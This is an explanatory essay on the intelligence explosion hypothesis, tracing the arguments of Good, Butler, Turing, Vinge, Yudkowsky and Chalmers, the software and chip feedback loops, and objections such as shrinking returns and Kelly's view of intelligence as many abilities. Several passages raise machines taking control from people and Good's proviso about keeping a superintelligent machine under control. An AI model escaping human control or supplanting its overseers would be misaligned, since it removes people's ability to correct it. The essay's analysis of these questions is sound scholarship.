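# The Intelligence Explosion: From Gradual AI Progress to Human Obsolescence

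## What is the intelligence explosion argument?

The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that once artificial intelligence (AI) becomes good at designing AI, each improved system would be better at making further improvements, and advances that would otherwise take years would arrive within months or less. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in 1965. For decades it interested mainly philosophers, science-fiction writers and a few computer scientists. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) now treat it as a current policy problem in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable systems.

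The intelligence explosion is one step in a longer argument. First, AI improves gradually until it reaches the human level, meaning it can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people can. It then becomes superintelligent, greatly exceeding the best humans in virtually all such work. Finally, people become obsolete. Each step needs its own support, and someone can accept one and reject the next.

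### Good's argument

Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Most of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, concerns a theory of how the brain works, which Good thought the builders of such a machine would need. The famous argument takes up one paragraph. In steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
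2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

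The argument assumes an ultraintelligent machine, one that outdoes everyone at everything intellectual, and gives no reason to think that anyone will build it. If someone does, step 3 is hard to reject, because the first such machine would be a far better designer than the people who managed to design it.

Step 4 is shakier. An explosion requires repeated improvements that don't shrink too fast. If each new machine adds half as much ability as the one before it added, the total gain never exceeds twice the first gain (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), however many rounds follow. Good writes "unquestionably" but gives no premise about the size of successive gains that would rule this out. Much of the later debate consists of attempts to supply that premise or refute it.

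In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) supposed that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with the potential of the baby Newton only a little more than that. People could educate the Newton machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. By "explosive" Good meant only that science would advance far faster than ever before, which is a much weaker claim than growth without limit. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, although he bet against it.

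Good had guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, and by 1965 thought it "more probable than not" that one would be built within the twentieth century. Both forecasts were wrong. This suggests that Good underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but it doesn't refute the claim about what would follow, which can't be tested until such a machine exists.

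*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) and *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) both quote the paragraph but stop just before the proviso in step 5. James Barrat, in a book excerpt published by Gizmodo, complained that writers almost always leave the proviso out, along with the opening sentence of Good's paper, which says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Without the proviso, the last invention sounds like a promise of leisure, but Good made that promise conditional on people keeping control of something much cleverer than themselves. He had already written about an "explosion" in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He thought it might end in either utopia or extermination, and concluded that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

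### The idea before and after Good

A century earlier, the English writer Samuel Butler had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, Butler compared the slow progress of animals and plants with the rapid progress from the lever to the machinery of a steamship. He argued that people were building their own successors and would end up being to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He called the outcome "simply a question of time". In Butler's picture, humans do all the improving, as breeders do with livestock, so there is no explosion. He noted that machines already helped to make other machines, but thought the day when they could reproduce without people was very remote. He even expected this dependence to protect people, because the machines would still need them for breeding,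 feeding and repairs.

Turing took up Butler's conclusion in a lecture to a discussion society in Manchester, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951). He expected machine thinking, once started, to surpass human powers before long, partly because machines would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. He thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

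The word "singularity", which many people now use for the whole subject, comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down. The mathematician John von Neumann used it in the 1950s for the point toward which accelerating technology seemed to be heading. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) tied it to superhuman intelligence. Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, argued that progress would speed up once something smarter than people was driving it, and would include creating even smarter things on an even shorter timescale. Vinge saw AI as only one possible route, alongside computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological enhancement. Vinge also disputed Good's proviso, arguing that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge wrote that it would be surprising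 if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, focused on the loop itself. In a December 2008 post called "Recursive Self-Improvement", he asked what happens when a process that is good at improving other processes is applied to itself. According to the summary that MinibearRex reposted on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky expected it either to flatline or to "FOOM", meaning runaway growth, and thought anything resembling the human pace of progress very unlikely. Recursive self-improvement was first pictured as a single program rewriting its own code. The term has since widened, and here it means any arrangement in which AI helps design better AI, which then contributes more, whether or not humans still take part. This already includes a company whose staff and AI models build the next model together.

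By 2013 Yudkowsky had turned Good's missing premise into a question that evidence might answer: how large are the returns when an AI reinvests its abilities in improving itself? If the returns are low, the process dies out. If they are moderate, it resembles the world economy, which has long reinvested its gains and grown at a roughly steady rate. The process becomes an explosion only if the returns are high and quickly reinvested.

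### Two arguments that are easy to confuse

Butler and Good both conclude that machines will leave people behind, and readers often take their reasoning for one argument. The premises are quite different:

- Continued progress: AI keeps improving → nothing halts it below the human level → the human level is not a ceiling → machines surpass people sooner or later.
- Feedback: AI becomes able to do AI research → better AI does that research better or faster → each gain more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the next → progress becomes explosive.

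The argument from continued progress does not depend on speed. It would still hold if humans did all the research and it took three hundred years. It assumes that progress will not stop or dwindle away before machines reach the human level, and that nothing special about that level will hold them there. An objection to explosive growth, such as that good ideas get harder to find, barely weakens this argument unless the difficulty brings progress almost to a halt.

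The argument from feedback requires stronger assumptions about returns than the argument from continued progress, but it doesn't require AI to be as capable at the start. Good began with a machine superior to people in everything, so he had to rely on the argument from continued progress to get to that machine. Modern versions need only systems that are good at AI research, even if they might still be poor at law or plumbing. But even if the feedback argument is right, AI may not get as far as people suppose, because a burst of rapid improvement could use up the available discoveries before reaching superintelligence.

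Yudkowsky made a related distinction in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One school of thought extends the smooth curves of past technology to predict when advances will arrive, while another expects a feedback loop to break those curves. Anyone who projects the historical growth of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that such AI would not change the pace of progress, which the second school denies.

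Keeping the two arguments apart also helps separate four questions, which are whether machines will surpass people, how fast, how smoothly, and whether people will then be obsolete. Butler's answers were yes, over the course of ages, gradually, and no, since the machines would still need their keepers. Speed and smoothness are the easiest to confuse, because "sudden" can mean either fast or discontinuous. People who study the subject call the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it the takeoff. A takeoff can be very fast without a discontinuity, which is a jump far above the earlier trend. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, has predicted that AI could make the world economy double in size every month to every year. In the scenario Yudkowsky builds around this forecast, growth rises continuously to that rate as AI takes over a growing share of the work.

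Obsolescence, the state in which outcomes no longer depend on human work or judgment, does not automatically follow from any of the other three answers. People can keep a job that a machine does better because the law requires a human or customers prefer one. Slow progress could also leave people with nothing to contribute, even without an explosion.

### How companies build AI today

Good's machine would design its successor much as an engineer designs an engine. AI development today looks rather different, which affects where feedback could enter the process.

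A modern AI system is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. During training, computers set these values automatically by feeding the network data, comparing its output with a target and adjusting the values to bring the next output closer. In the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing. In later stages, called post-training, it learns from human demonstrations or from its own attempts at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. A leading developer's main training run can take three months or more and uses a great many specialised chips.

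Because such a run is expensive, researchers first test their ideas in experiments, usually on a much smaller model. They change the network's structure, the mix of data or the training procedure, and estimate whether any benefit would hold at full size. These experiments compete with full-size training runs for the same chips.

Running the finished model, which the industry calls inference, also takes computing power, but a company can run many copies of one model at once, which is the biggest difference between AI and a human workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough capacity to generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on work for which a human expert would have a full day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible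 range from 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI of expert quality would need no more computing power to run than today's models and that no capacity is reserved for paying customers, so it is a better guide to scale than to actual headcount.

The four inputs to AI research are researchers, computing power, data and algorithms (the methods for training and running models). Research also produces better algorithms, so it improves one of its own inputs. Suppose a new method halves the computation needed to run a model of a given ability. The same chips can then run twice as many copies. If those copies do the research, the research workforce doubles without anyone hiring people or buying chips. When humans did all the research, better algorithms gave them better tools but did not add researchers.

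### Why software feeds back faster than chips

AI can improve AI by more than one path. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops, which differ above all in how long each round takes:

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data, better use of finished models | About three months to train a new leading model; far less for post-training |
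| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | Many months to bring new technology into factories and produce a stock of chips |
| Chip production | Mining, transport, and building and running factories, with robots | Years to build a new factory |

Once a software improvement works, a company can copy it to every machine it owns and set the improved system to work on the next problem almost at once. A better chip design takes longer to deploy because the chips have to be manufactured. Factories can begin printing a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate, from the growth of NVIDIA's sales, that printing as many chips as the world already has would take around a year.

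The time one round of the loop takes, called its generation time, matters as much as the size of the gain. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which went critical in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged late. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same ratio, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky offers this as an aid to thought and does not claim that intelligence behaves like uranium, but the same arithmetic applies. A modest gain per round adds up quickly if the rounds are short. If the gains are dwindling, however, shorter rounds only make the growth fizzle out sooner.

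Software is also likely to be the first loop that AI can run without people. The work is entirely digital, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it and train AI on the recordings. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on specialists outside those companies, who pass on their knowledge through apprenticeship. Chip production also needs capable robots. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect the loops to start in the order shown in the table, each adding to those already running. If software feedback is too weak to sustain an explosion, adding better chips, and later more factories, might still be enough, but each round would then have to wait for machinery and construction.

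## Does steady progress have to reach the human level?

None of these loops can start until AI is good enough to do the work, which is where the argument from continued progress comes in. Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and philosopher, gave a well-known modern version of it in a 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* Harris told the audience that anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is possible, "much less inevitable", must reject one of three assumptions:

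1. Intelligence is information processing in physical systems.
2. People will go on improving their intelligent machines.
3. People are nowhere near the highest possible intelligence.

Harris supported the first by pointing out that the brain is made of atoms and can think flexibly about many subjects, so matter can evidently do this. The second rests on people's desire for things that intelligence could provide, such as cures for Alzheimer's disease and cancer. For the third, Harris placed a chicken, an ordinary person and the mathematician John von Neumann on a line of increasing intelligence, and thought it overwhelmingly likely that the line extends far beyond von Neumann. In Harris's view, the speed of machor progress along this line does not matter, because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone". Harris had made the same point in an earlier essay for the website Edge,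 *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, writing that we "need only continue to produce better computers".

The conclusion doesn't follow from these assumptions alone. The first says that machines can be intelligent and the second says that they will get better, but neither says that they will get good enough. A valid version has to look more like this:

1. People are able to build some physical system that can do everything human intelligence does.
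2. They will keep improving their machines, and nothing will stop them for good before the machines reach the human level.
3. The improvements will extend to every ability that human intellectual work requires.
4. In each of those abilities, the improvements will add up to at least the gap that now separates machines from people.
5. So machines will reach the human level.
6. The human level is not the highest possible, and improvement will not end there.
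7. So machines will surpass people.

Premise 1 is slightly stronger than Harris's claim. The brain shows that a suitable arrangement of matter exists, but this doesn't guarantee that engineers can find one. Harris covers premise 2 with the phrase "unless we are interrupted". He leaves premises 3 and 4 out of the talk, and without premise 4 it is false that any progress is enough.

### Progress that never arrives

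Imagine a scale on which people score 100 and today's best machine scores 70. The machine gains 10 points in the first year and improves every year after that, but the gains shrink. They could shrink in either of these ways:

| Year | Each gain is half the one before (10, 5, 2.5, …) | Gains of 10, 10/2, 10/3, … |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 85 | 85 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 88.3 |
| 5 | 89.4 | 92.8 |
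| 10 | 89.98 | 99.3 |
| 11 | 89.99 | 100.2 |
| In the long run | never passes 90 | passes any level |

The halving gains always add up to less than twice the first gain, the same limit as in Good's argument, so the machine keeps improving forever but never reaches 90. In the other sequence the gains also shrink toward zero, but their sum has no upper limit, and the machine passes people in the eleventh year. The two sequences are identical for the first two years and differ by less than a point in the third, so a short record of progress would be a poor guide to which one AI is following.

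Harris asks the audience to imagine two doors. Behind the first, progress in computing stops for good, which he thinks would require the worst catastrophe in history. Behind the second, machines improve year after year until they are smarter than people. The machine with halving gains never stops improving, so it belongs behind the second door, but it stays below the human level.

Premise 4 depends only on whether the total gain exceeds the gap, so shrinking gains can still be enough. If the first gain were 16 points instead of 10, and each later one were half the one before, the machine would pass 100 in the fifth year, although it could never pass 102. Even when the total is unlimited, progress can be too slow to be useful. In the second sequence, the machine needs 83 years to reach 120 and about 248,000 years to reach 200.

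Steady progress doesn't have to reach the human level, because whether progress is steady depends on the scale used to measure it. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that exponential growth on one measure of intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic one. Similarly, a machine that closes half of its remaining distance to people every year makes steady progress when measured by the number of halvings, but it never reaches the human level. Stretching or squeezing the scale changes the size of the gains, but not whether the machine ever overtakes people.

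The philosopher David Chalmers made a related argument in *The Singularity* (2010), that AI somewhat above the human level would lead to superintelligence through a series of ever better systems. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the series would reach a limit if each gain were exponentially smaller than the last. Chalmers replied in 2012 that his argument already stipulates a minimum amount by which every system must surpass its maker. The same stipulation would repair Harris's argument, since a machine that gains at least one point a year gets from 70 to 100 within thirty years. But Chalmers concedes that this leaves open whether another gain of that size is always available.

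Past experience with AI gives some reason for doubt. Walsh observes that AI methods have often made the easy gains first and then run into great difficulty, and Chalmers grants that every path to AI has proved surprisingly hard. But this is evidence about single methods, and researchers can change methods. Suppose the machine with halving gains has almost reached 90 when someone finds a new approach that again adds 10 points, then 5, then 2.5. The machine passes 100 in the second year after the switch. Walsh, who uses the halving example to argue against runaway self-improvement, nonetheless predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. He thought people might have to program much of it "painfully" themselves.

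### Two reasons to think the human level is within reach

Premise 4 requires a reason to believe that the available improvements are large enough. Chalmers gives two such reasons in defence of his own first premise, that there will be human-level AI "before long, absent defeaters". He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "human-level" to mean at least as intelligent as an average person. In 2010 he put the chance of such AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

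The first ground is brain emulation, a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that it is a complex system whose parts obey laws, and that people will be able to emulate it before long. An emulation would behave roughly as a person does, so it would count as human-level AI.

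Engineers who copy a brain are aiming at a design that already works, and they needn't know why. So even if shrinking gains stalled every other method at 90, short of the human level, this one would still be open. It could also stall if scanning and simulation stopped improving too early, but then the sceptic would have to suppose that separate lines of research all stall below the same level.

Brain emulation is at an early stage. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a software replica of a fruit fly's brain that controls a simulated body, which the company Eon Systems demonstrated in March 2026. The replica has 139,255 neurons and about fifty million connections, and the simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae. It cannot form memories, because the model has no rules for changing the connections with experience. A human brain has about 600,000 times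 as many neurons, and an emulation that couldn't learn could not match a person at most intellectual work. Stanford researchers have begun a five-year effort to collect data for a "digital twin" of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful.

None of this conflicts with Chalmers's schedule, which is very slow. In the 2012 reply he allowed until the end of this century to simulate individual cells, their connections and how those connections change. He added a second century for the remaining structure inside neurons and across the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

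In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that emulating a brain may be impractical. In theory any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation, but only if it has unlimited memory and time. Real computers have neither, so an emulated brain might run too slowly to be useful. Kelly concludes that only something very like living tissue will think very much as people do, and that the closer engineers get to brain tissue, the cheaper it becomes to just make a human. He is right that emulation could be possible but impractical. But whether it would be too slow depends on how much detail it needs and how cheap computing becomes, neither of which follows from the theory of computation. And AI that thinks quite differently from people could still do the same work.

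Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar comparison with flight, which birds and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

The mere fact that intelligence evolved on Earth may be weak evidence about how hard it is to produce, because we would observe this however unlikely it was. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) imagine that intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Everyone able to think about the question would still live on a planet where it did. If its evolution here took extraordinary luck, engineers can't count on repeating it.

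How much this objection weakens the evolutionary argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. On one view, the self-indication assumption, your existence favours theories on which there are many observers, and so favours the theory that intelligence evolves easily. People who reject that view have to look for evidence in the history of life, such as the fact that octopuses evolved considerable intelligence on a separate branch. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that such considerations answer the objection wholly or moderately, and that the evolutionary argument should still raise people's confidence in human-level AI.

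Shulman and Bostrom are less encouraging about a plan to rerun evolution on a computer. Simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, and the fastest supercomputer of 2012 reached 10^16. Ordinary computers were then improving tenfold every 6.7 years, and a century of progress at that rate would end just short of the lowest figure. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25.

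Chalmers has since given evolution a secondary role and now rests the premise mainly on emulation. Neither argument shows that the current method, training large neural networks, will reach the human level. Together they suggest that a ceiling just below the human level would be an odd coincidence. That is not proof, but it is much stronger than Harris's argument, which relies only on there being some progress, however small.

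### What could interrupt it

Harris's conclusion could also fail because people stop improving AI. Chalmers allows for this with "defeaters", which he defines as anything that keeps intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. He names disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He doesn't count everything that would prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because then the claim that it will come "absent defeaters" would be almost empty. If a machine is stuck at 90 because no better design is within reach, that isn't a defeater, since people lack the ability to build a better one. Chalmers's premise would be false in that case.

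Harris considers only disasters, such as nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid impact, as ways progress could stop. He is probably right that nothing less would end progress permanently if people still wanted it, because they could rebuild after anything milder. But people might stop wanting it, and a treaty or a general loss of interest could halt the work without damaging civilisation. Harris rules this out, saying "there's no brake to pull" because intelligence is too valuable for people to give up.

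The psychologist Steven Pinker is less sure. In a podcast interview, *AI in the Age of Reason*, he sees no reason in principle why silicon could not do what a brain does, but says that whether it ever happens depends partly on "whether we even want to". People want cures for cancer, but developers might meet that demand with specialised tools rather than one machine that can do everything.

Active prevention is difficult for a different reason, rivalry between countries. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not block such AI, because doing so would make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. He still thinks that if anything prevents such AI, it will most likely be a lack of motivation to build it or a motivation not to. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter agrees that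 disinclination is the most likely obstacle, but thinks it "not very" likely. Whether governments should try to slow AI down is now a practical question, and because they could try, "inevitable" is too strong a word.

### Could the brain do something no machine can?

Some philosophers and scientists reject Harris's first assumption. The logician Kurt Gödel had proved that for any consistent set of formal rules rich enough to cover arithmetic, there is a true statement the rules cannot prove. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, and so can't be a machine that follows those rules. The physicist Roger Penrose developed a similar argument and proposed that the brain relies on quantum processes that no computer program can reproduce.

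The usual reply to the argument from Gödel is that a mathematician can see that the statement is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody would know that about rules complicated enough to describe a human mind. In practice, AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove.

Chalmers thinks Penrose's argument fails, but would make little difference even if it succeeded, because Chalmers's premise doesn't require AI to be a computer program. Penrose accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism, so if it uses some exotic quantum process, people might build a device that uses the same process.

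This reply defends Chalmers's argument more fully than Harris's. If Penrose were right, seventy years of better digital computers would have brought people no closer to the missing ingredient, and people would need to do much more than "continue to produce better computers". Premise 1 would still hold, but past progress would no longer support premise 4.

The logician Selmer Bringsjord makes the objection more technical. He argues that ordinary computers belong to one class of machine and humans to a more powerful one, and that no machine in the lower class can create one in the higher. Chalmers replies that there is little reason to put humans in the higher class. Even if all humans belong in the lower class, that class includes everything from mice to Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any person is near the top. The rule about creation also covers only what a computer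 can do with its own resources and digital inputs. A computer that can manipulate physical processes outside itself might use them to build a more powerful kind of machine.

The philosopher John Searle accepted that a computer might simulate a brain perfectly, but denied that this alone would make it think or understand anything, just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Even if he is right about minds, his objection does not affect the argument here, because a simulated calculation still produces a real answer. Chalmers therefore proposes measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, and notes that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

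Other critics say that information processing leaves out something essential, such as understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers answers that the argument doesn't depend on equating intelligence with information processing. Anyone who prefers can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout, and engineers can give an AI a robot body and others to interact with. Harris therefore needs only a weaker first assumption, that intelligence, whatever it involves, depends on physical processes that people can reproduce. A critic who denies this would have to hold that something non-physical steers the brain and that no one could copy its effects. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

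### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

The argument so far has relied on a scale of intelligence with people at 100, which Kelly rejects. He thinks intelligence is a bundle of many abilities that vary separately, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus in order of intelligence. A squirrel remembers for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other respects. Kelly expects AI to develop in the same way, into many kinds of minds that are better than people at some things and worse at others. If he's right, Harris can't place chickens and von Neumann on a single line of intelligence.

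*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on a Princeton University technology policy blog, argues that intelligence can be meaningfully compared even though it may have many dimensions. A baseball centre fielder needs several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is better than the post's author at all of them, and is therefore a better centre fielder, even though no single number measures ability at the position. A machine could likewise be smarter than people by being better at every dimension of intelligence. A commenter objected that everyone knows which skills a centre fielder needs, but nobody has a comparable list for intelligence.

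The objection is much weaker if one compares AI with people on tasks instead of underlying abilities. Whether AI has reached the human level is then a question of fact, because nobody needs a theory of intelligence to check whether a machine diagnoses illnesses or drafts contracts as well as people do.

So the argument's conclusion survives Kelly's objection if we compare machines and humans task by task, but its premises become harder to satisfy. Machines have to close the gap in every task, and a huge lead in arithmetic can't make up for a shortfall in judgment. Suppose there are 100 kinds of task and machines have a 99 per cent chance of eventually mastering each. If the chances were independent, machines would have only about a 37 per cent chance of mastering them all. The chances surely aren't independent, since one improvement in training often helps with many tasks at once, but it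 is still much more plausible that machines will never master a few tasks than that progress will halt altogether.

Kelly argues that we should expect exceptions because engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a machine that does everything will do nothing especially well. At most, this would show that a general machine does worse than specialised ones. It could still outperform people, who are also general-purpose and whose brains have to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. A data centre has neither limit. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay replying to Kelly, similarly argues that the trade-offs that constrain human thought need not constrain artificial minds.

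Kelly also compares AI with the machines of the industrial revolution. He says that together they outdo any human body at running, lifting and cutting, but that after 200 years no single machine beats an average person at everything. The comparison is fair, but it supports the opposing view at least as well. Employers never needed a universal machine to replace muscle power, because a collection of specialised ones was enough. Similarly, a collection of AI systems, including one that passes each job to the right specialist, could meet the task-by-task standard even if no single system were good at everything.

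The feedback argument doesn't even need a general notion of intelligence. Chalmers restates it in terms of one ability that grows through its own use and others that grow along with it. If programs that are better at programming can write programs that are better still, programming ability could take off whether or not "intelligence" refers to anything. How much else would improve with it is an open question, and Chalmers finds such improvement more plausible for science than for happiness.

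On the task-by-task view, machines overtake people in one kind of work after another, and the two may never be evenly matched. Shulman and Bostrom noted in 2012 that software was already superhuman in many fields, so a uniformly human level was unlikely except in a close copy of a brain. Harris called the human level a "false goal" for the same reason. By the time machines catch up with people at the last task, they will have been far ahead at many others for years.

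## Why would machines go beyond the human level?

Chalmers gives a separate argument, with two premises, that machines will go far beyond the human level once they reach it. He uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, by which he means a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His extension premise is that human-level AI will lead to AI+, and his amplification premise is that AI+ will lead to AI++. He expects each stage "soon after" the one before, meaning within decades, unless a defeater such as a war or a ban intervenes.

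The extension premise is the easier one to defend. Going beyond the human level might take only one more round of the work that produced human-level AI, and people could do that work themselves. Superintelligence might take dozens of rounds, and Chalmers relies on the machines to carry them out.

### Improving a method that already works

Chalmers calls a method of building AI extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, an improved version will produce AI+, almost by definition. So the premise depends on whether the method that first reaches the human level is extendible, or at least leads quickly to one that is.

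Some methods of creating intelligence are not extendible, meaning that improving the method doesn't produce greater intelligence. Reproduction has always produced human-level intelligence, but, as Chalmers remarks, it doesn't follow that better sex would produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since even a perfect copy of an ordinary person's brain would produce only an ordinary mind. This is a difficulty for Chalmers because emulation is his main reason for thinking that machines can reach the human level at all. He replies that engineers could find an extendible method by modifying an emulated brain or learning from it how thinking works.

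Machine learning looks more promising, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. A language model first learns to predict human writing, and its progress at imitating people might level off at what people can do, much as emulation would. But models also train on problems with checkable answers, and this kind of training has no built-in stopping point at the human level. A program that checks proofs, for example, will accept a correct proof whether or not any person could have found it. The risk of leveling off is more serious for work that only people can grade.

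Chalmers doubts that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, though the extension premise would be false if they were. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently produced human intelligence and had happened to stop at the upper limit. He also thinks humans are unlikely to be on a local peak, where every small change to the design makes it worse. Minds can vary in so many ways, he argues, that some path upward probably exists, and designers can jump to a distant design that looks promising without passing through the designs in between.

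### Advantages that need no new ideas

Even an emulation that nobody knew how to improve would have advantages over the person it copied. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists many of them in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons and can communicate about two million times faster. A computer may need many more steps than a brain to do the same thing, so it wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster. But an emulation running just a hundred times faster than the original person would do a year's work in less than four days.

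The ability to copy AIs may matter even more. Training one human physicist takes many years, but a company with one AI physicist could run as many copies as its chips allowed. The copies could also share what they learn, whereas every human student has to start from the beginning.

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence:

- Speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster.
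- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group or individual.
- Quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, however many of them try.

More chips could provide the first two forms without any advance in understanding, though they would suit different work. In the guide's example, someone looking up a fact on the internet would find it in a tenth of the time if they thought and acted ten times as fast, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom expects that each form could eventually build the others, so the differences between them would matter less in the long run.

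### Faster is not the same as smarter

Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, doubts that speed should count as intelligence. If two programs always give the same answers but one gives them sooner, it is not obvious that the faster one is more intelligent. People are more intelligent than dogs, but not just because they think faster. Walsh makes the same point, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) repeats his example that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks.

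The example works because a dog can't play chess at any speed. A human-level AI would start with abilities that a dog lacks, such as following a long argument and writing down results for later. *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a discussion of the same book, points out that a person with enough time can even carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, and asks whether a quality superintelligence is then any different from a very fast human. In practice it is different, because people would first have to find the right program, and following its steps wouldn't make them understand the result.

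Hutter also thinks there may be a limit to how much extra speed helps. If an AI speeds up while its surroundings do not, it has more time to think about each observation, but observations don't arrive any faster. Its decisions improve at first, but it can learn only so much from the same information. A physicist who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for the particle accelerator to produce data. In mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, extra speed should help much more.

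### What happened in games and mathematics

Chess and Go were the first famous tests of whether machines would stop at the human level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading Go player Lee Sedol in 2016. Programs for both games kept improving afterwards. But Deep Blue could only play chess, and both games have fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against itself as often as its makers like.

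Mathematics is a much broader test. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve school competition problems in 2024. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Research results began to appear the same year. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a team that tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases and equalled it in 36. One of the mathematicians thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results with a few months' work.

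The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems with known answers, to measure progress at this level. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13 per cent of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 38 per cent. By September 2026 the best score had risen to 98 per cent, which OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* for its model of that name.

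The first and last scores are not for exactly the same set of problems, because Epoch AI revised the test in June 2026. The new version has 43 problems, according to systems-analysis.ru. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems. That access doesn't seem to explain the rise, at least up to GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 55 per cent of the problems OpenAI had not seen and only 25 per cent of those it had seen.

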